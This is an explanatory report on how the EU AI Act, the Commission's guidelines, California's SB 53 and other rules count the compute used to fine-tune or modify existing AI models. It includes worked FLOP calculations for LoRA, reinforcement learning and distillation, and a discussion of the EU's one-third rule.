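# How AI laws count compute spent on fine-tuning and modifying existing models

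## Fine-tuning, training compute and the laws that count it

Some AI laws set compute thresholds, which classify models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, and SB 53, California's law on the most powerful ("frontier") models, has one of 10^26. Developers whose models exceed the threshold have extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety plan. The thresholds are simple enough to apply when a company trains a model from scratch, but much harder to apply when someone gives a finished model a little more training, which is a common way for outsiders, including defence ministries, to adapt a model to a special job.

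A trained model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Pre-training is the first and normally the largest round of training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act, describe it as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds a model's general capabilities.

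Developers can build on a trained model in several ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Continued pre-training keeps the original training method (for a language model, usually predicting the next piece of text) but uses new material from one field, such as medical journals or military manuals. It tends to need more data than fine-tuning, and so more arithmetic. Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers that works alongside them. This saves a lot of memory but not as much arithmetic, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Distillation trains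 one model, generally a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another. It fits this list less well, because the model that supplies the outputs does not change.

"Modification" means any change to a trained model's weights by any of these methods. The original model is the model that someone starts from. A downstream modifier is a person or organization, other than the original developer, that modifies it.

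Compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. If all eight billion people alive did one such operation every second, they would need about 400,000 years to complete 10^23 FLOP and about 400 million years to complete 10^26. FLOP here always means a number of operations, although chip makers use a very similar abbreviation for operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how the two are related. An Nvidia A100 chip has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a week would therefore take roughly half a million such chips.

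### Why legislators chose training compute

Legislators who wanted to regulate the most capable models needed a way to identify them, preferably before they were on sale. Capability can't be tested until a model exists, and a developer may be able to adjust its score on a particular benchmark without changing much else. Training compute can be estimated earlier. A large run needs thousands of chips, which somebody has to reserve and pay for, so the company knows roughly how many operations it will use before the run starts. The European Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate compute before starting a large pre-training run, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold.

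Training compute also tracks capability, at least on average. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the size of a model's errors, and models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. The Commission argues more simply that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for each.

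Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, point out that a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. They also note that a high compute threshold spares small developers, because compute is expensive. On their 2024 assumptions about chip rental, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments.

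Neither Heim and Koessler nor the Commission claims that compute tracks risk closely. Compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that the result is "a very crude proxy". The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. It exceeds the 10^23 FLOP mark that the Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose AI model (one able to do a wide range of distinct tasks), but it is not one because it can only transcribe. Thresholds can also miss capable models, because training methods improve each year and produce more capability from the same number of operations. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds may go out of date quickly for reasons like this.

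Heim and Koessler reply that regulators should use a threshold only as a first filter, to identify which models to examine more closely, and that tests of the model itself should determine what safeguards it needs. Law in other fields works this way. The EU's Digital Services Act identifies very large online platforms by a count of 45 million monthly users, and the closer assessment of risk comes afterwards. This defence of compute thresholds seems about right for newly trained models, but it is weaker for modified ones.

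### What modification does to the count

One argument for measuring training compute is that a developer who uses less of it to avoid a legal threshold, with the same methods, gets a weaker model. This holds for developers who train a model from scratch, but not for those who download the weights of a model that another company has already trained with 10^25 FLOP. They get that model's capability with the weights and need compute only for their changes.

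Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the compute used for pre-training. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model called Swift, where it was about 200%. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Those estimates cover all such improvements, not just fine-tuning, and both sets of figures describe models from 2024 or earlier. Even so, they suggest that a fine-tuning run that barely changes the compute total can greatly affect what the model does.

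Heim and Koessler concluded that a threshold should count only pre-training compute, for three reasons. Research on scaling laws relates performance to pre-training compute, so there is no comparable evidence for a total that includes later stages. Fine-tuning uses so little compute that including it would hardly change the total. And people fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often independently of the original developer, so measuring every version would burden many people for little benefit.

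The last of these is a serious practical point. The second is weaker than it appears, because the small amount of compute fine-tuning uses is also why a count of operations can miss a change that matters. To address this, Heim and Koessler propose that whoever evaluates the original model should fine-tune it first, to see what it can be made to do. That may work where the evaluators can guess what later users will want, but it is less reassuring if the later user is an army with data that no evaluator has seen.

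Lawmakers in the EU and California, by contrast, chose to count the compute used for fine-tuning. Anyone drafting such a rule has to settle three questions.

The laws differ first in which operations they count. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts the compute a developer spends generating its own non-public training data, including data it discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission excludes safety testing, failed experiments and, in a distillation, the compute that trained the parent model, so a small model can learn from a very large one without adding the large model's total to its own. SB 53 has a much shorter list: the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications".

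The treatment of compute also depends on who modifies the model. When the original developer keeps working on its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, from the start of the large pre-training run onwards. It treats an outsider's work separately. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service and never holds the weights, the Commission would decide the case on its facts, and it regards control of the weights as a factor that may be important. California's definitions are less clear. The total for a frontier model includes the original training run, but a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. If someone makes a small modification to another company's very large model, the result fits the definition of a frontier model more clearly than that person fits the definition of a frontier developer.

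A fixed threshold is a set number of operations, such as 10^26, whatever the size of the original model. A relative threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute, and the Commission's is one third. Under a cumulative count, the law adds the modification compute, meaning the operations spent on the change alone, to the compute of the original training run and compares the sum with a threshold, usually a fixed one.

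Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP modifying a model that was trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The modification uses about 6% of the original training compute, well below a one-third threshold, and on its own it is also far below a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But the cumulative total is 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the fixed threshold.

If the original model was already above 10^26 operations, even an afternoon of fine-tuning would produce a model whose cumulative count exceeds the threshold. Who a cumulative rule covers therefore depends heavily on whether the original developer's operations also count as the modifier's. The rule covers almost everyone who modifies a large model if they do, and almost no one if they don't.

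### The instruments and their status

The rules have changed quickly, especially in the United States. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In its last days, the Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that covered, among other things, the weights of some models above the same threshold. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule remained in place until November 2026. A new interim rule then rescinded it, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*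 (2026) gives 19 November as the new rule's effective date.

The new rule also has a numerical threshold, but it is based on chip speed rather than the number of operations that went into a model. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating of how fast the chips can work. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence is also necessary where someone uses remote access to train models for customers from those countries.

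Congress has not passed a compute threshold for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would cover developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was still revising the text and Obernolte had not yet signed on to her changes.

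The states have got further. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024, and signed the narrower SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision when the Future of Privacy Forum published *California's SB 53*. Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). By September 2026 Illinois also had a frontier safety law, which *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists with those of California and New York. Utah's HB 286, which used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, passed a House committee without a dissenting vote but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

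The EU has left its law unchanged, and the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The duties on these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The one-third threshold has a weaker legal basis than the other rules because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

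| Instrument | Date | Status in late 2026 | In a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked, January 2025 | Notice to the government above 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | In force | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 session | Vetoed, September 2024 | A separate fixed line for fine-tuning |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Rescinded, November 2026 | Export controls on some weights above 10^26 operations |
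| European Commission guidelines | July 2025 | In use, not binding | Relative line of one third for downstream modifiers |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force | Cumulative count against 10^26 operations |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Signed, takes effect January 2027 | Frontier law with a compute threshold |
| Utah HB 286 | 2026 session | Died in the state Senate | Would have used a 10^26 line |
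| Illinois frontier safety law | By September 2026 | Enacted | Third state law on frontier safety |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Proposed, under revision | Would set a federal 10^26 line |
| US interim rule on remote access to chips | November 2026 | In force | Chip capacity instead of training operations |

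## How the operations in a fine-tuning run are counted

For most language models, a fine-tuning run takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that pass through the model during the run. The European Commission gives this formula in an annex to its guidelines, along with a list of what developers should include and what they may leave out. Specialists in measuring compute mostly agree about the formula but disagree about parts of the list. These disagreements matter most in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own training material.

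### Where 6PD comes from

A language model consists mainly of layers, each with its own grid of weights. When a token passes through a layer, the computer multiplies each weight by one of the numbers that represent the token and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so a model with P weights needs about 2P operations to process one token and about 2PD to process D tokens. This calculation, called the forward pass, is all that a finished model runs when it answers a question, so generating text also takes about 2P operations per token.

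Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the cost from the algebra of a single layer. Let X be the numbers that enter the layer, W its weights, Y = XW the numbers that leave it, and E the error in the model's final output. The backward pass reaches the layer with ∂E/∂Y, the rate at which the error changes as Y changes. From this the computer calculates two things:

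∂E/∂W = Xᵀ(∂E/∂Y)

∂E/∂X = (∂E/∂Y)Wᵀ

The training program uses ∂E/∂W to adjust this layer's weights and passes ∂E/∂X back to the layer before, where the same calculation starts again. Both are matrix multiplications as large as the one in the forward pass. Each therefore costs 2PD across the whole model, and the backward pass costs 4PD. Altogether:

C ≈ 2PD + 4PD = 6PD

The research institute Epoch AI uses the same two-to-one ratio of backward to forward operations. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* adds that the last step, updating the weights, usually takes few enough operations to ignore. The first layer is a small exception to the two-to-one ratio. It has no layer before it and so doesn't need ∂E/∂X, which makes its ratio one to one, according to Epoch AI's *Backward-forward FLOP ratio*.

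A larger omission is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the arithmetic for attention at T/8d of the rest, where T is the length of the text in tokens and d is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent one token. With a width of 8,000, attention adds about 6% when the texts are 4,000 tokens long, and doubles the total at 64,000. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the simple formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The results were 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a gap of about 6%. Somebody who fine-tunes a model only on very long documents would need the detailed count.

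Two counting conventions can also distort a comparison. Some developers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, converts these figures by counting each pair as two operations. The other convention is that D, the number of tokens processed, includes repeats. One model in the Commission's annex was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D was about 10 trillion. Repeats are common in fine-tuning, where the dataset may be small, and three passes over a dataset take three times as much compute as one.

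### Adapters and mixtures of experts

In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, an adapted layer has the form W′ = W + γBA. W is the original grid of weights, which stays fixed, A and B are two much smaller grids, and γ is a constant. Because W stays fixed, the computer can skip ∂E/∂W and save 2PD. It can't skip ∂E/∂X, because adapters in earlier layers can only learn if the error signal travels back to them through the fixed weights. That leaves 2PD for the forward pass and 2PD for the backward pass, or 4PD, plus the full six operations per token for each of the adapter's own parameters. If the adapter has a parameters:

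C ≈ (4P + 6a)D

Full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 48 billion operations per token. Thinking Machines Lab describes adapters for a model of this size that range from 3 million to 700 million parameters. Training the smallest takes about 32 billion operations per token, or 67% of the full amount, and training the largest takes about 36 billion, or 75%. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* also gives about 67%. Putting adapters only in the last few layers saves more, because the backward pass can then stop early and the operation count falls towards 2PD.

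Training an adapter takes a third less compute than full fine-tuning, but the saving is only useful if the adapter works as well. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even the smallest adapters did. They fell behind when the dataset held more information than they could store. A developer who wants to change how a model behaves can therefore often use an adapter, but one who wants to teach it a large body of knowledge may need full fine-tuning, which takes the full 6PD operations.

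For mixture-of-experts models, P should be the number of active parameters, those that a single token uses. Some layers in these models contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Thinking Machines Lab used in its tests, has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, as its name indicates. Training it on a billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. A developer who used all 30 billion parameters in the formula would report ten times that amount.

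The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it gives the formula 6PD only for "some dense large language models", in which every token uses every weight. For other models, it gives a general rule, which is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. This rule gives the same result as counting active parameters, which Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI both recommend.

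### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all. The European Commission writes it as

C = N · L · H · U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips actually achieved. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so U is well below 100%. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs.

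Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens, about as much text as several thousand books. By the first method, full fine-tuning takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and fine-tuning with a small adapter takes 4 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

Suppose the company knows only that it ran 32 Nvidia H100 chips for 9.2 hours at 40% utilisation. The Commission uses 989 trillion operations per second as the H100's peak speed. The hardware estimate is 32 × 33,120 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40, which again comes to 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. With an adapter, the same chips would finish in a little over six hours. Both versions are far below the law's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is about 24,000 times the compute of the full version.

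The two methods agree here because the example assumes the right utilisation. If the company had guessed 50%, the hardware estimate would have been 5.2 × 10^20. Epoch AI prefers to count operations directly for this reason. Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They proposed that developers report both figures and that regulators use an average of the two. The Commission didn't adopt this proposal, and lets providers use either method or one of their own.

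One of the Commission's examples suggests that a count based on chip-hours can differ greatly from one based on 6PD. The Commission estimates that training a language model with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 chip-hours and an assumed 50% utilisation. For 6PD to give the same figure, the model would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. The chips may have run well below 50% utilisation, or they may have done work that 6PD doesn't cover, such as running a larger model whose outputs the small one was trained to imitate.

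A chip-based figure includes every operation the chips performed, but the European Commission excludes some of them. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results (activations) during the forward pass and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating all of them takes another forward pass, which brings the total to 8PD, or 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP in the example. The Commission excludes this recomputation because it doesn't improve the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. A company that takes its utilisation figure straight from the chips' activity logs would include those operations by accident.

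### What the Commission includes and leaves out

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This broad principle comes from one of the AI Act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation), which gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission also lists how the principle applies to particular cases, but says the list is incomplete and may change.

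Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model produced, probably makes the biggest difference to a modifier's count, because the total for non-public data includes the operations used to generate it, even for samples that were discarded. Suppose a model writes its own training examples and the developer keeps one in ten. The model generates ten tokens for each one kept, which takes 20P operations, and training on the kept token takes another 6P. The total is 26P per kept token, more than four times the 6P given by the 6PD formula. If the same data were on a public website, the count would be 6P per token.

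The Commission exempts public data because a developer who collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which of it a model wrote. But read literally, the exemption also covers a developer who generates data and then publishes it. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept this from a company just under a threshold.

Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data. They argue that it can train any number of models, much like text written by people, and that a company that makes its own data shouldn't face a higher count than one that buys it. They concede that the recital names synthetic data. Generating this data can take a lot of compute. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff estimate that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training, which they call an extreme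 case. Much of that data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A developer who buys text from another company's model this way usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has, and so can't calculate the operations to report.

Failed experiments are exempt if they contributed only lessons for the developers. This fits a little awkwardly with the rule on discarded samples, which counts a whole batch if the developer keeps even a few samples from it. If the batch is useless and the developer starts again, none of it counts. The exemption may matter a lot for fine-tuning, since developers often try many settings and keep the best result. Frontier Model Forum guidance also excludes discarded versions. A team that makes twenty attempts and releases one would probably report a twentieth of the compute it used.

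The European Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that go into a new model, whether the developer starts from one model or merges several by averaging their weights. Suppose two teams each spend 10^22 FLOP specialising the same original model, which took 10^24 FLOP to train, and someone then averages the results. Adding the full compute for both models gives 2.02 × 10^24 FLOP, which counts the original training run twice. The Commission doesn't say how to treat this overlap. Erben and colleagues would count the shared run once, for a total of 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP, and this seems the only sensible reading.

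Erben and colleagues disagree more clearly with the Commission about models assembled from separate parts. If a developer builds a mixture of experts from ten models that took 10^25 FLOP each, the total is 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues would use the largest single figure, 10^25, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute, but they have seen no sign of it so far. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, models that work side by side, such as a chatbot and a safety filter, remain separate unless someone has trained them together.

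In distillation, the Commission exempts the compute used to train the parent model, or "teacher", but doesn't mention the compute used to run it to produce outputs for the smaller "student". If the teacher writes text that the developer keeps private, the synthetic data rule applies, which points towards counting that compute. If the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, only the general principle applies, but it also points towards counting the compute.

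Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. A teacher with 405 billion parameters needs 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP to process the same tokens, about seventeen times as much. Training the teacher, which is exempt, takes far more compute still, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI objects to the exemption because the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. It cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

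The Commission also exempts the training of auxiliary models. These include reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and value functions, which predict the eventual score partway through an attempt. Epoch AI objects to this exemption too, because a model that learns from scores can only be as good as the scoring. However, Erben and colleagues considered converting improvements in a reward model into an equivalent number of operations in the main model and concluded that no reliable method exists.

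The exemption for safety testing and other evaluations is uncontroversial. It is useful because it leaves a company near the threshold with no reason to cut back on tests.

| Question | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Include, with discarded samples | Exclude if reusable | No recommendation |
| Merged weights | Include | Include, shared part once | Include if trained together afterwards |
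| Failed experiments | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |
| Numerical precision | All operations equal | All operations equal | All operations equal |
| Tolerance | 30% error in the estimate | No detailed tracking below 20% of the total | Approximations below 5% |

All three count every operation equally, whatever its precision (the number of digits the computer carries through each calculation). Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a run can finish in half the time with the same count. Anyone using the hardware method therefore has to use the chip's peak speed at the precision of the run. Equal treatment is reasonable because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at different precisions, as Erben and colleagues explain.

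The European Commission's 30% margin applies to the reported figure, so a provider that honestly estimates 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP is within the margin even if the true figure is slightly above 10^25. Providers must document their assumptions, and those who notify the Commission give their estimate to two significant figures. That is more precise than the margin justifies.

Under a cumulative count, this margin is much larger than the compute used in most fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues calculated the compute for one stage in the training of Tülu 405B, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built on an existing model. The institute trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. A fixed copy of the model also processed each pair as a reference, which raised the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP and raised the model's average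 test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The original model had taken about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and 30% of that is 24,000 times the compute used in the stage. Including or omitting a modification like this therefore makes no practical difference to a cumulative count unless the original model was already almost exactly at the threshold.

### Two definitions and one reinforcement-learning run

The European Commission's cumulative definition of training compute includes everything on its list. This definition applies to models with systemic risk and to any model that a provider is checking against the 10^25 threshold. For all other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It also uses this narrower definition for the 10^23 mark for recognising a general-purpose model. Both definitions give 6PD for ordinary fine-tuning on human-written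 text, but they can give different totals for reinforcement learning.

For example, the same model with 70 billion parameters might make a million attempts at a set of problems, at 4,000 tokens each, and write 4 billion tokens in all. A simple program scores the answers. In many methods the model learns from differences between its attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem where every attempt gets the same score. The developer drops those problems and trains on the remaining 1 billion tokens. Writing all the attempts takes 2 × (7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) = 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, and training on the ones that remain takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

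Under the cumulative definition, the attempts are private synthetic data, so the developer includes all of them and the total is 9.8 × 10^20. Read literally, the narrow definition covers only the updates, which total 4.2 × 10^20. Erben and colleagues also refer to compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, but they include the compute used to produce material that depends on the model's current state, as these attempts do, if that material then goes into an update. This adds the quarter of the attempts that the developer kept, for a total of 5.6 × 10^20. Their study is an outside contribution that the European Commission released in October 2025, three months after its own guidelines, and it isn't binding.

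If the developer replaced the checking program with a reward model of 70 billion parameters that read every attempt, the run would use another 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The Commission's exemption for reward models covers only their training. Running one contributes to the main model's capabilities, so that compute should probably count under the general principle. Erben and colleagues would include it.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP |
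|---|---|
| Updates to the weights | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| Updates and the attempts kept for training | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| Updates and all attempts | 9.8 × 10^20 |
| Updates, all attempts and a reward model that reads them | 1.5 × 10^21 |

The highest total is almost four times the lowest for the same run. Using an adapter would cut the compute for the updates by a third but would not change the compute for generating the attempts, so the total under the cumulative definition would fall by only about 14%.

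The gap can be much wider. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and searched through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that producing one move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took 10^11, over 500 times less. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so it wouldn't be a general-purpose model. But if a language model learned in a similar way, whether its training run counted as large or small would depend almost entirely on which definition applied.

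Developers in the United States have much less guidance. According to Epoch AI, President Biden's executive order followed the usual practice of adding pre-training to post-training (everything done to the model afterwards) and left out synthetic data. SB 53 names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but gives no formula, list of exclusions or margin of error. "Computing power used for reinforcement learning" would most naturally include generating the model's attempts, and could include training the reward model, which the Commission exempts. A company could defend several totals for the run above, and a regulator might never learn which one it had chosen. *FLOP around and find out*, a paper on checking compute under an international treaty, points out that the thresholds in both the AI Act and SB 53 rely on self-reporting by developers.

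### How large reinforcement learning has become

These differences matter because reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of training. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. In 2025 it reported that the compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would soon take up most of the total. Its growth would then soon have to slow, because it could no longer grow much faster than total training compute.

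Figures for individual models are scarce. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published more than its competitors. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning that taught DeepSeek's R1-Zero model to reason took one fifth as much compute as pre-training. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. For the related R1 model, Erben and colleagues put reinforcement learning at about 20% of the total budget, but they take this figure from an earlier estimate by Ege Erdil, so it may not be independent of Epoch AI's.

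There is reason to doubt this estimate. Thinking Machines Lab reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or 5.3 million attempts in total. If each attempt was 10,000 tokens long and DeepSeek kept them all, the model wrote and trained on about 53 billion tokens, using 2P operations per token to write and 6P to train. If its pre-training covered 15 trillion tokens at 6P operations per token, the reinforcement learning used about 0.5% as much compute as the pre-training, whatever the value of P.

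Each attempt would have needed more than 400,000 tokens for the share to reach one fifth. Thinking Machines Lab capped attempts at about 8,000 tokens in its experiments and still saw models check their work and backtrack, although it notes that longer reasoning does better. The share would be higher if measured in chip time instead of operations, because chips often wait on memory while a model writes one token at a time, but this seems unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference. The 0.5% depends on assumptions about the length of the attempts and the amount of pre-training, and either could be off by a factor of two or three, but one fifth still looks much too high as a count of operations.

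Reinforcement learning's share of compute may no longer be negligible. R1-Zero dates from early 2025, and at the growth rate Epoch AI reports, a share of 0.5% would become 50% within six to ten months. Even a small share can have a large effect, as R1-Zero's mathematics scores show. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a small adapter could reproduce the R1-Zero results, because each scored attempt gives the model only about one bit of information to store. It hasn't tested this on a model of that size, but if it is right, an outsider could get much the same improvement with even fewer counted operations.

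## The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. According to one of the Act's recitals, modifying or fine-tuning a model can turn it into a new one, but no article specifies how much change that takes. The European Commission proposes a threshold in section 3.2 of its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In its view, a downstream modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

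### The legal test behind the number

The Commission starts from EU product law. According to the Blue Guide, an official manual on that law, a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type". Most fine-tuning changes a model less than that, so the Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), its capabilities or its systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models).

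Because a change in generality or risk is hard to measure, the Commission adds an "indicative criterion" based on compute, which isn't part of the legal test itself. A modification meets the criterion if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, with both amounts as defined in the guidelines' annex. The criterion isn't conclusive, since the Commission says it will always have to assess individual cases. A modifier could in principle exceed one third without becoming a provider, or become a provider while using far less.

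The European Commission is less careful in its published answers to common questions. There it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the only example it gives is using more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines don't rule out that a modification using little compute could make a company a provider, but a company that read only the answers would conclude that it never could.

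The Commission expects a modification this large to change a model enough that regulators and companies building on the model need new documentation. That much training also takes a lot of data, which raises copyright questions. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do to that risk. These are good reasons to give duties to whoever makes a large modification, but they don't explain why the line is a third instead of a tenth or a half. The Commission cites no experiments on this point. It also admits that few modifications now reach the line, and describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking".

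### Fixed lines in the draft, a relative line in the guidelines

In April 2025 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, published a first version of the rule for comment in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). This version set its cutoffs at a third of two fixed thresholds rather than a third of the original model's compute. One threshold was the Act's 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk, and the other was 10^22 FLOP, which the AI Office proposed as the threshold for a general-purpose model.

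| Question | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Mark for a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Line for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP | One third of the original model's compute |
| Line for modifying a model with systemic risk | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | One third of the original model's compute |
| A modification that takes an ordinary model's total above 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk duties, if the modifier could be expected to know the original figure | No separate rule |
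| Large later training by the original developer | New model above the same fixed lines | Same model |
| Effect of crossing the line | Presumption | Indication |

The Commission says in the final text that it made the change because a fixed threshold treats the same modification differently depending on the model's size. Training on a given amount of data takes more operations in a large model than in a small one. Under the draft's lower threshold, a company could have trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens before becoming a provider. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it would have reached the threshold after about 7 billion tokens. A relative threshold allows the same proportion of new data in both cases.

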